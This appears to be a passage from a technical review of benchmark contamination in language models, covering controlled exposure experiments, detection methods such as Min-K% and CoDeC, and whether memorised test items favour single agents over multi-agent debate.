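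Singh created 2,048 families of such tasks, half in Python and half in the database language SQL. For each language he trained two adapters, small sets of extra weights added to an existing model. Adapter A learned the correct values for one half of the families and adapter B for the other half, with each value appearing 64 times in the training data. Every family thus served as its own control. The effect of exposure is the average, over all families, of

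accuracy with the adapter that saw the family − accuracy with the adapter that didn't

Both accuracies come from the same tasks, so differences in task difficulty can't explain the effect. Singh ran the experiment on Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. He also tested a paraphrase of each task and a restructured version with tables, columns or data fields renamed. All effects below are in percentage points.

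| Model and language | Unexposed | Exposed | Effect | Effect after paraphrase | Effect after restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | +3.22 | +3.21 | +3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | +7.20 | +7.50 | +2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | +10.66 | +10.31 | +5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | +4.26 | +4.09 | +4.51 |

Every effect was statistically significant. Paraphrasing hardly changed the effects, and restructuring cut two of the four by about half or more. The effects are modest, given how often the training data repeated each value. If a model guesses whenever it can't recall a value, they correspond to recalling about 4% to 14% of the values. But Singh ran the adapters at less than half strength, so the size of the effects partly reflects his settings.

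Singh's results differ from those of Schaeffer and colleagues largely because the models had to remember different things. Schaeffer's small models learned a long text that began with the exact words of the problem, so new wording removed the only cue they had for recalling it. Singh's models learned a link between a key and a value, both of which stay the same in every version of the task. That link would fail if the correct answer changed, as it does when Henry's trip becomes 70 miles long, but Singh's tasks don't include such changes.

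| What the model learned | New wording, same answer | New numbers, new answer |
|---|---|---|
| The text of one solution | fails | fails |
| A link between the problem and its answer | succeeds | fails |
| A method for this type of problem | succeeds | succeeds |

The scoring differs too. In Singh's test the model picks one of four values, so even a faint memory can lift accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. On MATH a faint memory raises accuracy only if it is enough to get the model to the correct final answer, which is why a single copy of the test changed the loss but not the accuracy.

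The models also differed in size and prior training. Singh's had 7 billion and 31 billion parameters and had already learned a lot of language before the exposure, so they could probably recognise a paraphrase as the same task. The largest model in the MATH experiment was about one-twentieth the size of Mistral 7B and was exposed to the test while it was still learning to predict ordinary text. Because the two studies differ in all these respects at once, comparing them can't show how much each one matters.

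### How much carries over to the largest models

These experiments show that exposure can raise a single agent's score, but they all tested one model at a time, so none measured the effect on a team. Singh's models had to reply with a single value, so they didn't write a chain of thought.

The largest current models are also far more capable than the ones in these experiments, which limits what they can gain from memory. A memorised answer raises the score only on a problem that the model would otherwise get wrong. If a model has memorised a share m of the items, and would solve a share s of all items without exposure, then

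inflation ≈ m(1 − s)

provided that the memorised items are as difficult as the rest and the model recalls them correctly. With a fifth of the items memorised, a model that can solve 60% of a benchmark unaided gains eight points, and one that can solve 95% gains only one. The small models in the MATH experiment could solve almost nothing, so practically their whole score was inflation. On GSM8K, which the best models have nearly solved, memory can't add much any more. It can add more on a difficult benchmark.

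The experiments also used unusually large amounts of test material. For the 344-million-parameter model, 100 copies of the MATH test made up about 2% of all its training text. Reaching the same share in a training set of ten trillion tokens would take more than 140,000 copies. But larger models gained more from a given number of copies, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the number of copies or their share of the data matters more. They also found that adding fresh text weakened the effect of contamination, and large models are trained on a great deal of it. The threshold of about 100 copies therefore can't be applied to a commercial model. In the fine-tuning experiment on six benchmarks, test problems made up more than a quarter of the examples, which is very unlikely to happen by accident.

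Spiesberger and colleagues came closest to testing a realistic level of contamination. From their search of Olmo 3's data, they estimated that about 4 training items in 10,000 are semantic duplicates of test items. When they fine-tuned Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 on data with that share of reworded MuSR problems, accuracy on unseen MuSR problems rose by 10 to 11 points. However, the reworded problems were synthetic, and the search had found no natural duplicates of MuSR. This shows that a small share of reworded test material in fine-tuning data can raise accuracy, at least on a benchmark where the model still has much room to improve.

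## How much are scores on well-known benchmarks inflated, and how can anyone tell?

In the controlled experiments above, researchers chose each model's training data. With a commercial model, outsiders usually don't know whether the training data included a benchmark. They can write a new test that resembles the benchmark and compare the model's scores on the two, or look for signs that the model has memorized the benchmark.

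Comparing scores gives an answer in points, but the gap mixes two things:

accuracy on the old test − accuracy on the new test ≈ inflation + extra difficulty of the new test

The second term is how much accuracy a model that had seen neither test would lose by moving to the new one. A ten-point gap could therefore reflect ten points of inflation or none.

### New questions in the style of GSM8K and MMLU

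In an unusually careful comparison, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write new problems in the style of GSM8K without help from any language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote another that needed the same number of steps. Other people then solved the new problems without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed all the checks. The researchers then reduced these to 1,205 problems so that the answers matched those in GSM8K in size, and called the collection GSM1k.

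The researchers also checked whether the two tests were equally hard. People who tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of a set of five were right 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.36 problems from GSM1k and 4.07 from GSM8K, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, did about equally well on both tests, but this is weak evidence because neither model can solve many problems of this kind.

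The worst models scored about eight points lower on GSM1k. (*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* cites a maximum of 13%, but the version of Zhang and colleagues' paper that covers models up to July 2024 gives 8%.) Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size. The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no gap, and some Claude models did better on GSM1k. With tests of this size, a single model's gap has a standard error of nearly two points at 80% accuracy, so the smallest gaps could be due to chance.

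Contamination doesn't fully explain even the larger gaps. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test, as a rough sign of exposure. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Two versions of Mistral's Mixtral-8x22b had the lowest and highest probabilities of all the models, yet their gaps were similar. The Llemma models assigned the text a very high probability and had almost no gap, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. A developer can also create a gap without exposing the model to any test item, by collecting training problems that resemble the benchmark or by releasing whichever version of the model scores best on it.

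Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company took special care to clean the data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve such problems without having seen them, so memorizing them would barely raise its score.

*GSM-Symbolic (2024)* instead turned GSM8K problems into templates so that a program could vary the names and numbers. Accuracy tended to fall when the numbers changed. This could happen because a model recalls the old answers, as in the 70-mile version of Henry's trip, because its method for solving the problem is unreliable, or because the new arithmetic is harder. Zhang and colleagues add that templates cover only a tiny part of the possible problems, since the story stays the same.

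*MMLU-CF (2024)*, a replacement for MMLU, drew new multiple-choice questions from a wider range of sources, applied three rules meant to prevent accidental leaks, and kept the test questions private. GPT-4o scored 73.4% on it with five examples in the prompt, compared with 88.0% on MMLU. The 14.6-point gap is larger than any that Zhang and colleagues found, but MMLU-CF was also meant to be challenging, so some of the gap may reflect harder questions. Nobody can say how much of it is inflation without a model known to have seen neither test.

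### Problems from before and after a model's cutoff

Programming contests provide fresh problems with reliable dates. *LiveCodeBench (2024)* collects problems published since May 2023 on the websites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. A model can't have trained on a problem published after its cutoff, the date its training data ends. In the original 2024 results, GPT-4o, whose official cutoff was November 2023, did worse on LeetCode problems from that month onwards. A 33-billion-parameter coding model from DeepSeek solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September. These monthly figures are rough, because the first 400 problems were spread over eleven months and three websites.

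On AtCoder, accuracy stayed fairly level over the same period. If contest problems in general had become harder, accuracy should have dropped there too, so the LeetCode drop suggests contamination. This evidence isn't conclusive, since LeetCode's own problems may have become harder.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting (2026)* deals with this by adding control models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data ends after the newest problem in the test. Their exposure doesn't change at the older model's cutoff. Any drop in their accuracy at that date should therefore reflect harder problems, and the method subtracts it:

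leakage ≈ (target before − target after) − (controls before − controls after)

Suppose GPT-4o solves 50% of the problems from before its cutoff and 35% of those from after, while the controls fall from 80% to 70%. Difficulty would then account for 10 points of GPT-4o's 15-point drop, and exposure for the other 5. The comparison for GPT-4o uses about 207 problems from the 160 days before October 2023 and 194 from the 160 days after. The subtraction assumes that harder problems lower every model's score by the same number of points, which may not hold when the controls are much stronger than the target.

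The absence of a drop can also mislead, because having a model rewrite a benchmark's questions can hide the drop even when the model under test saw the originals. *Test of Time (2025)* used OpenAI's o4-mini to rewrite those first 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same algorithms still solved them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown a clear drop after their cutoffs on the original problems, but the drop disappeared on the rewritten ones. Perhaps the new wording no longer triggered recall of the older problems, or perhaps the rewriting evened out differences in difficulty.

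### Finishing a question from its first half

In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (July 2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues reported a much more direct sign of exposure. They gave models only the first part of a test question and let them continue. One question from MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, asks for how many whole numbers n above 1 the number 2<sup>24</sup> is a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word, reasoned through it and reached the correct answer, 7. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question.

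The researchers repeated this on six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the share of questions that each model completed exactly after seeing the first 60% of the question.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.60% | 21.20% | 3.80% |
| AMC | 42.17% | 33.73% | 0.00% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.00% | 13.33% | 0.00% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
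| Minerva Math | 0.37% | 0.37% | 0.00% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Llama's low figures show that the endings are hard to guess, and the zeros on the newest tests suggest that Qwen isn't simply better at guessing them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 questions, but to only 2.0% of those from LiveMathBench. Minerva Math is older than Qwen2.5, yet the models could complete almost none of it, so age alone doesn't determine how much of a benchmark a model has memorized. Wu and colleagues report similar results for the later Qwen3 models.

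These figures show exposure but don't measure how much it inflates scores. If a model has memorised half of MATH-500 but could solve 70% of the benchmark without memorisation, the formula from the previous section gives an inflation of 0.5 × (1 − 0.7), or 15 percentage points.

Such exposure can also make an ineffective method look useful. Several studies had reported that Qwen2.5 improved on MATH-500 after reinforcement learning, even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues reproduced this and then tried the same training on freshly generated arithmetic, where only correct rewards gave steady improvement. They concluded that random rewards had mainly helped the model retrieve memorized answers. Some of the original improvement came from the model adapting to the prompt format.

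### OpenAI's withdrawal from SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model must fix a bug in a real Python project, and hidden tests check the fix. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites models' exposure to the tasks during training and faulty tests.

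To check whether models had seen the tasks in training, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 knew each task and its solution, and could change its approach over 15 turns. A second model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. Each of the three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task in some cases. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini wrote out the new rule for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change.

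Faulty tests made this exposure more valuable. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its earlier model o3 often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many had tests that required details missing from the task description. A model may be able to supply those details if it has seen the original repair, but otherwise it can only guess. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its chain of thought that the software had introduced it around version 4.1. If recall accounted for all 31 successes, it added about six points to the score on the 500 tasks. Recall may have added further points on the ordinary tasks.

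OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of exposure. It later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, with problems such as overly strict tests and misleading instructions. So a benchmark's retirement is not in itself evidence of contamination.

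### Why no standard correction exists

The 2024 results on GSM8K rule out subtracting the same number of points from every single-agent baseline on that benchmark. A correction of eight points would suit the worst-affected models but wrongly penalise the leading ones. The gap on MMLU-CF can't serve as a correction for MMLU because it also reflects the difficulty of the new questions. Results also depend on the setup. For instance, Zhang and colleagues put five worked examples in every prompt, and random sampling can weaken recall.

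Correcting only the baseline would create a further error. Suppose a single agent scores 90% and a team running on the same model scores 91%. Subtracting eight points from the single agent's score would increase the team's lead from one point to nine, although the team's score may be just as inflated. Any correction has to be based on evidence about the particular model, benchmark and method.

### Testing for exposure directly

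If testers could identify the exposed items, they could leave them out. The most direct way to identify them is to search the training data. OpenAI did this for GPT-3 in 2020 by looking for runs of 13 words that a test item shared with the training text. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, the search flagged more than 90% of the examples in some benchmarks. A match doesn't prove that the model saw the answer, since a passage quoted in a question may appear on the web without the question or its answer.

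Likelihood tests use the probabilities that a model assigns to the text of a question. Perplexity, the simplest, is low when the model finds the whole text predictable. Its weakness is that ordinary, repetitive text is also predictable. Min-K% looks only at the fragments that the model found hardest to predict. It finds the probability of every fragment given the text before it, picks out the lowest k%, often 20%, and averages their logarithms:

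Min-K%(x) = (1/|E|) Σ<sub>i∈E</sub> log p(x<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>i−1</sub>)

Here E is the set of chosen fragments. In a ten-fragment sentence with k = 20, E contains two fragments, which might be numbers that a reader could not have predicted. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02, the score is about −4.3. If the model has seen the sentence and gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, the score rises to about −1.4. The tester flags any item whose score is above a chosen threshold.

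Another method, CDD, needs only the model's answers. The tester records one answer with randomness switched off and then samples, say, 50 more with some randomness. If many of the samples are almost identical to the first answer, the model may have memorized it. Order tests rely on the order in which a benchmark's file lists its questions. A model that wasn't trained on the file should assign the published order about the same probability as any other order, so if it assigns the published order a higher probability than almost all random ones, it was probably trained on the file.

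| Method | What the tester needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | The training data | Paraphrases and translations |
| Completing a question | The model's outputs | Exposure without word-for-word memory |
| Perplexity and Min-K% | The probability of each fragment | Exposure in another wording or language |
| CDD | The model's outputs | Learning that still leaves the answers varied |
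| Order test | The probability of each fragment | Questions seen singly or in another order |

Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, tested several of these methods on small models trained on data containing 1, 5 or 10 copies of test items from GSM8K, HumanEval or MATH. Across 27 combinations of benchmark, number of copies and type of training, perplexity did better than chance in 26, Min-K% in 25 and CDD in only 7. With a single copy of the GSM8K items and full fine-tuning, perplexity separated seen from unseen items perfectly, while CDD got 50%, the same as guessing. Sela chose the thresholds on the same items used for scoring, so all the methods would probably do somewhat worse in practice.

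Rewording a problem defeats most contamination detectors. *LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on old competition problems that Qwen2.5-7B could complete exactly. Perplexity flagged 87.6% of the originals but only 29.2% after another model had rephrased them. The completion test's detection rate fell from 100% to 16.7%, but the 100% was guaranteed because the researchers had used that test to select the problems. The paper's own method, which tracks how the model's preference for an answer develops through its internal layers, caught 63.1% of the rephrased problems. It requires access to those layers, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

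A leak can have a large effect on scores without being detected. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) trained four models on Arabic translations of the MMLU test and then gave them the English version. Accuracy rose in all four, from 57.7% to 69.0% in a Mistral model and from 55.3% to 58.1% in a Qwen model. Min-K%++, a refinement of Min-K%, did no better than chance at identifying the exposed questions. Some of the improvement may have come from extra practice at multiple-choice questions, because the models that saw the translations also had more training data overall. Even so, a negative result from a contamination test in English would not have shown that these models were clean.

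### How later training hides the signs in reasoning models

Detection is harder still in reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Wang and colleagues also tested ten detectors in the experiments where they leaked six benchmarks into fine-tuning data. They measured each detector's AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen seen question a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows the AUROC of the four best detectors on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before and after brief reinforcement learning on clean questions.

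| Detector | After fine-tuning on leaked questions | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 89.13% | 80.14% |
| Loss | 75.48% | 61.26% |
| Min-K% | 74.96% | 61.27% |
| Max-K% | 69.83% | 52.35% |

LiRA did best, but it assumes that the tester has access to data like the model's training data. The other three need only the model's probabilities, and after 156 training steps they were close to guessing, even though the benchmark scores stayed inflated. Developers of reasoning models often train for many more steps. More fine-tuning on clean examples didn't hide the leak in the same way, so additional training alone doesn't explain why detection got worse.

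Wang and colleagues trace this effect to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO and related methods that limits how much a single update can change the model. Before reinforcement learning, the model assigns higher probability to its correct answers to seen questions than to its correct answers to unseen ones, and the detectors rely on this difference. Correct answers to unseen questions therefore have more room to rise in probability. They also vary more, and clipping reduces the influence of the most unusual ones, so training favours the typical ones. The probability of correct answers to unseen questions then catches up with that of correct answers to seen questions. Without clipping, GRPO lowered the AUROC of the Loss detector by 2.20 points instead of 14.22. The derivation assumes that reinforcement learning uses benchmark questions, but the effect also appeared in experiments with clean questions.

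The signs were even weaker in the four models that could already reason at length before Wang and colleagues fine-tuned them on half of each benchmark. The average score of the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, rose from 59.83% to 69.24%. LiRA's AUROC ranged from 52% to 66% across the models, and most of the other detectors stayed near 50%. The detectors had to use answers the model wrote during the test, because an outsider wouldn't have the chains of thought used in training.

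This training raised the models' confidence on both seen and unseen questions, which left little difference for the detectors to pick up, and removing the flagged items would not have corrected the score.

### Auditing a model through its outputs

Many companies no longer reveal the probabilities behind their models' answers, which rules out likelihood tests. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that needs only the next fragment the model writes. The tester gives the model the start of a document and checks whether it continues correctly, then repeats this with excerpts from three similar documents placed before it. The excerpts tend to help with text the model wasn't trained on, because they show it the style and subject, but they tend to interfere with recall of memorised text.

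The score depends on how often the excerpts change the result. If they correct h predictions and spoil s others, it is

score = s / (h + s)

In one document from a small model's training data, the excerpts corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11, which gives 11/13, or 0.85. In a 2025 patent, too recent for the model to have seen, they corrected 10 and spoiled 1, which gives 1/11, or 0.09. The full method combines these counts across many documents and tests only 16 positions in each, chosen because they are likely to be informative.

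On 11 openly available models with known training data, the method separated seen from unseen collections with an average AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.732 for verbatim completion. The signal persisted after fine-tuning and training on human preferences in most of the models tested, with a modest fall from 0.910 to 0.859 in one. Lau and colleagues didn't repeat this test with the kind of reinforcement learning that hid the leak from Wang and colleagues' detectors. The unseen collections were also newer than the seen ones, so differences in style or subject may have made the two easier to separate.

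The results were much less clear for five large models available through public interfaces. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, which made the test unreliable. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, texts that had very probably been in the training data scored close to new ones from 2026. MMLU scored no higher than the new texts on any of the five models. This doesn't rule out that they were trained on it, because a strong model predicts familiar kinds of text so well that the added excerpts change few of its predictions, leaving little for the test to measure.

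## If all agents share one model, why would contamination favour the single agent?

Contamination explains a strong baseline only if it inflates the single agent's score more than the team's. It isn't obvious why this would happen when the agents are copies of the same model and so have memorised the same test items.

Discussion doesn't add to what the agents have memorised. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves that when all agents receive the same evidence, their messages can't add information about the answer beyond that evidence. The messages can still help, because a real model doesn't make full use of its evidence on the first attempt. Which setup benefits more from memorised answers depends on whether working in a team makes recall more or less reliable.

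### Splitting the multi-agent gain

Suppose a model has memorised a share c of a benchmark's items. On those items the single agent's accuracy is a<sub>s</sub> and the team's is a<sub>m</sub>. On the remaining items the accuracies are s and m. The multi-agent gain on the whole benchmark is then

gain = c(a<sub>m</sub> − a<sub>s</sub>) + (1 − c)(m − s)

This is simple bookkeeping rather than a finding from the literature. If the memorised items are as difficult as the rest, the gain without contamination would be m − s, so contamination changes the gain by

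c[(a<sub>m</sub> − a<sub>s</sub>) − (m − s)]

A negative result favours the single agent, and the size of the result depends on how well each system recalls the answers. In the examples below, the model has memorised 40% of the items. On the other 60%, the single agent scores 50% and the team scores 58%, so the team's gain without contamination is 8 points.

| | Single agent's recall | Team's recall | Single agent's score | Team's score | Gain |
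|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both recall everything | 100% | 100% | 70.0% | 74.8% | +4.8 |
| The team loses some answers | 100% | 85% | 70.0% | 68.8% | −1.2 |
| The team votes on uncertain memories | 70% | 84% | 58.0% | 68.3% | +10.3 |

When both systems recall every memorised answer, the gain shrinks from 8 points to 4.8. This is a ceiling effect, because a team can't improve on questions the single agent already gets right. But perfect recall can't make the gain negative. Even if the model had memorised 90% of the benchmark, the team would still lead by 0.8 points.

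Such a small lead is easy to miss. Items that both systems always get right don't help show which is better, so a 1,000-question test with 400 memorised items is only as informative as 600 new questions. A researcher may find no significant difference and conclude that using multiple agents doesn't help, although it does on new problems.

A high single-agent score leaves a team little room to improve, whether it comes from contamination or skill. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025), GPT-4o-mini solved 93.2% of GSM8K problems alone, which left at most 6.8 points for a team to gain. Three copies reached 94.4% after a debate. The lack of room explains the small gain, but these scores don't show whether the model remembered the problems or could do the arithmetic. This ceiling is not the only limit, since Kim and colleagues found that gains from teamwork tend to run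 out at a baseline accuracy of only about 45%.

The gain becomes negative only if the team loses answers that the single agent recalls. If it recalls 85% of the memorised answers and the single agent recalls them all, the team ends up 1.2 points behind despite being better at new problems. The order of the two systems reverses when

c > (m − s) / [(m − s) + (a<sub>s</sub> − a<sub>m</sub>)]

With these figures the threshold is 0.08/0.23, or about 35% of the benchmark. If the team lost only 5% of the memorised answers, the threshold would be 0.08/0.13, or about 62%. Such shares are possible for some models. In Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed more than half of the MATH-500 questions word for word, but Llama 3.1 8B completed fewer than 4%.

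Contamination can also favour the team. Suppose that the model recalls each memorised answer only 70% of the time, that the items have two options, and that five agents vote without influencing one another. The chance that at least three of them are right is

0.7<sup>5</sup> + 5(0.7<sup>4</sup>)(0.3) + 10(0.7<sup>3</sup>)(0.3<sup>2</sup>) ≈ 0.84

The gain rises to 10.3 points, so contamination makes the team look better than it is. The extra points come from the vote, and voting over five samples from a single model would produce them too.

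Voting helps only when recall is better than even. For an odd number of voters K, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that two more voters change the accuracy of the vote by an amount proportional to

[p(1 − p)]<sup>(K+1)/2</sup> (2p − 1)

where p is the chance that one voter is right. This is negative when p is below one half. If each agent recalled an answer 40% of the time, a vote among five would be right only 32% of the time. With more than two options, the wrong votes may split between several answers, so the right answer can win with less than half the votes.

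The 84% figure also assumes that the model is equally likely to recall the answer to every item. If it always recalls the same 70% of the answers and never recalls the others, all five agents agree on that 70%, and the vote recovers none of the rest.

### What could make a team lose memorised answers?

Random sampling is one plausible cause. In Schaeffer and colleagues' small models, a high temperature removed most of the benefit of contamination, especially on long solutions. Comparisons often set a single agent that uses greedy decoding against a team whose agents sample at random. Suppose greedy decoding recalls every memorised answer and each sampling agent recalls 70%. The five-way vote would raise the team's recall to 84%, leaving it 1.7 points behind the single agent on the whole benchmark. This gap would come from sampling rather than from the agents' discussion, and running the single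 agent at the same temperature would remove its advantage.

Debate's longer transcripts may be another cause. A model that has memorised a solution as the text that follows a question may find it harder to recall when other text comes between them. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debate questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, three rounds used an average of 19,571 tokens per question, compared with 1,172 for a single greedy answer. About two-thirds of the debate's tokens were in the prompts, which included other agents' messages from the second round on.

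Role prompts put unfamiliar text around the question, and messages from other agents add text that may contain a wrong answer. The extra text could interfere with recall of a memorised answer regardless of its content, or an agent could recall the right answer and then abandon it because the others disagree. The evidence for these two mechanisms comes from different experiments.

### Extra text can disturb memorised text

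*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of interference to detect contamination. Its method, CoDeC, measures how a model's confidence in one item from a dataset changes when another example from the same dataset is added to the context. As in Lau and colleagues' test, the added text tends to help with new material and interfere with memorised material.

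The tester first records the average log-probability that the model assigns to the fragments of an item x. The tester then puts another randomly chosen item in front of x and measures the same fragments again, leaving out the first ten because the switch between texts affects them. The change in confidence is

Δ(x) = average log-probability with the added item − average log-probability without it

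and the dataset's score is the percentage of items for which Δ(x) is negative. If the added item lowers the model's confidence on 900 of 1,000 items, the score is 90%. To reduce the effect of chance, Zawalski and colleagues averaged Δ(x) over five random draws.

One of their examples uses Pythia 1.4B, whose training data predates GSM8K. A word problem about tickets to a ball game made a problem about the number of boys and girls in a class more predictable, although the stories had little in common. But when they used physics abstracts from Pythia's training data, an abstract about a trapped ion made one about trapped atoms less predictable, even though the subjects were close.

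Across 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUROC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K%. Nearly all training datasets had CoDeC scores above 80%, and nearly all unseen ones were below 60%. Fine-tuning models from four families on chosen datasets raised the scores for those datasets above 90% each time. For one version of Qwen2.5, the CoDeC score was 100% on GSM8K's training set, which Qwen's developers had deliberately included in the model's training data, but 27% on the test set.

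These results make it plausible that a team's extra text weakens recall, but applying them to messages between agents is an inference. CoDeC measures the probability the model assigns to a given text, not whether it answers a question correctly. Its score counts how often the model's confidence falls, even slightly, and a small fall may not change the answer.

The added text also differs, since CoDeC adds another item from the dataset, while an agent's message discusses the same question. When Zawalski and colleagues chose the most similar item instead of a random one, the score fell to 0% on unseen MMLU questions and also fell on training datasets, so more similar text helped more. A message that works through the same question may therefore help the model recall its answer, at least if the message is correct.

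A single agent whose prompt includes worked examples from the benchmark is closer to the CoDeC set-up than a debate is. If added examples weaken the model's recall of answers, they could hurt this single-agent baseline too.

Zawalski and colleagues also found that, after they fine-tuned a small Pythia model on GSM8K, it relied heavily on a few earlier fragments of the current question to make its predictions and almost ignored the added ones. The rest of a team might likewise have little influence on an agent that has firmly memorised an answer. That would be consistent with a small average loss of confidence, but it would make a large loss of correct answers less likely.

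The evidence for role prompts is more indirect. Adding labels and changing the spacing lowered CoDeC scores even on training data, and the researchers suggest that unfamiliar labels may break the memorised pattern. Instructions to act as a doctor or a mathematician might also break it.

Model size may also matter. Llama-Nemotron-Ultra, with 253 billion parameters, had contamination scores below 20% on every benchmark, while a related model with 4 billion parameters had high scores on several. Zawalski and colleagues think that larger models rely less on memorised patterns, although the two models' training data also differed. If so, extra text would disrupt recall less in the large models that now lead the benchmarks.

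Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment included a closer test of irrelevant text in a debate. In one condition, each message from another agent was a sampled answer to a different MMLU-Pro question, cut or repeated to match the length of the real message. Accuracy on 250 questions was 55.0%, compared with 56.7% in the ordinary debate and about 55.9% for a vote over the agents' first answers. After two rounds of reading irrelevant answers, accuracy was about one point below that vote, well within the margin of error. The experiment doesn't show how many questions the model had memorised, so gains on other questions could have hidden a loss on those.

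### When agreement replaces a right answer

Other agents' answers can do more harm than the length of their messages does. A debate corrects some wrong agents and misleads some right ones. If a large majority of agents are right at the start, misleading even a small share of them can outweigh the corrections.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates the point at which this happens. Let t<sub>ic</sub> be the chance that a round turns an incorrect agent into a correct one, and t<sub>ci</sub> the chance that it turns a correct agent into an incorrect one. If the agents' average accuracy is p before the round, it is afterwards

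p′ = p(1 − t<sub>ci</sub>) + (1 − p)t<sub>ic</sub>

The change is therefore

p′ − p = (1 − p)t<sub>ic</sub> − p t<sub>ci</sub>

Setting this to zero gives the conformity threshold:

p* = t<sub>ic</sub> / (t<sub>ic</sub> + t<sub>ci</sub>)

Debate raises average accuracy when agents start below p* and lowers it when they start above. With t<sub>ic</sub> = 0.3 and t<sub>ci</sub> = 0.1, p* is 75%. Agents that start at 50% gain 15 points from corrections and lose 5 to misleading messages, for a net gain of 10. Agents that start at 95% gain only 1.5 points and lose 9.5, for a net loss of 8, even though wrong agents are three times as likely to switch as right ones.

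Each round moves accuracy closer to the threshold p*, whether it starts above or below. As long as t<sub>ic</sub> + t<sub>ci</sub> is no more than one, each round multiplies the distance from p* by 1 − t<sub>ic</sub> − t<sub>ci</sub>, which is 0.6 here. Agents that start at 95% accuracy fall to 87% after one round and about 82% after two.

Contamination can therefore favour the single agent. Suppose agents start at 95% on memorised items and 50% on the rest. If 40% of the items are memorised, the average is 68%, and one round of debate adds 2.8 points instead of the 10 it would add without contamination. Once more than about 56% of the items are memorised, the average passes 75% and debate lowers the score.

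But the formula uses only average accuracy, so it gives the same result for agents that solve 95% of a benchmark whether or not they have seen it before. The threshold could explain why a strong single agent beats a debate, but it isn't evidence that contamination made that agent strong.

It also describes the average agent, while most debates end with a vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi considers a simpler case in which agents sometimes copy a randomly chosen peer. Copying leaves their average accuracy unchanged but makes their answers more alike, until the vote is no better than one agent's answer. If five agents each independently recalled an answer 70% of the time, their vote would be right 84% of the time. If they then copied one another until they all agreed, that would fall to 70%. In the MMLU-Pro experiment, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer to 16.4% of the questions after debate,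 compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

### Do agents switch at constant rates?

The threshold assumes that an agent's chance of switching doesn't depend on how many others agree with it. Several experiments contradict this. Wynn and colleagues found that agents were less likely to abandon a correct answer when more of the other agents had given it. The rate also varied with the model, the benchmark and the round. In the logical-reasoning debates of *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that started in a correct majority ended with the correct answer more than 97% of the time, while those facing an incorrect majority did clearly worse.

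*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses separate rates for correct agents switching to a wrong majority's answer and wrong agents switching to a correct one. In its debates, agents outside the largest group switched to that group's answer 38–62% of the time. When agents only reconsidered their own answers or received random noise, the figure was 10–25%. Agreement among peers makes agents switch more often, but they also switch without it.

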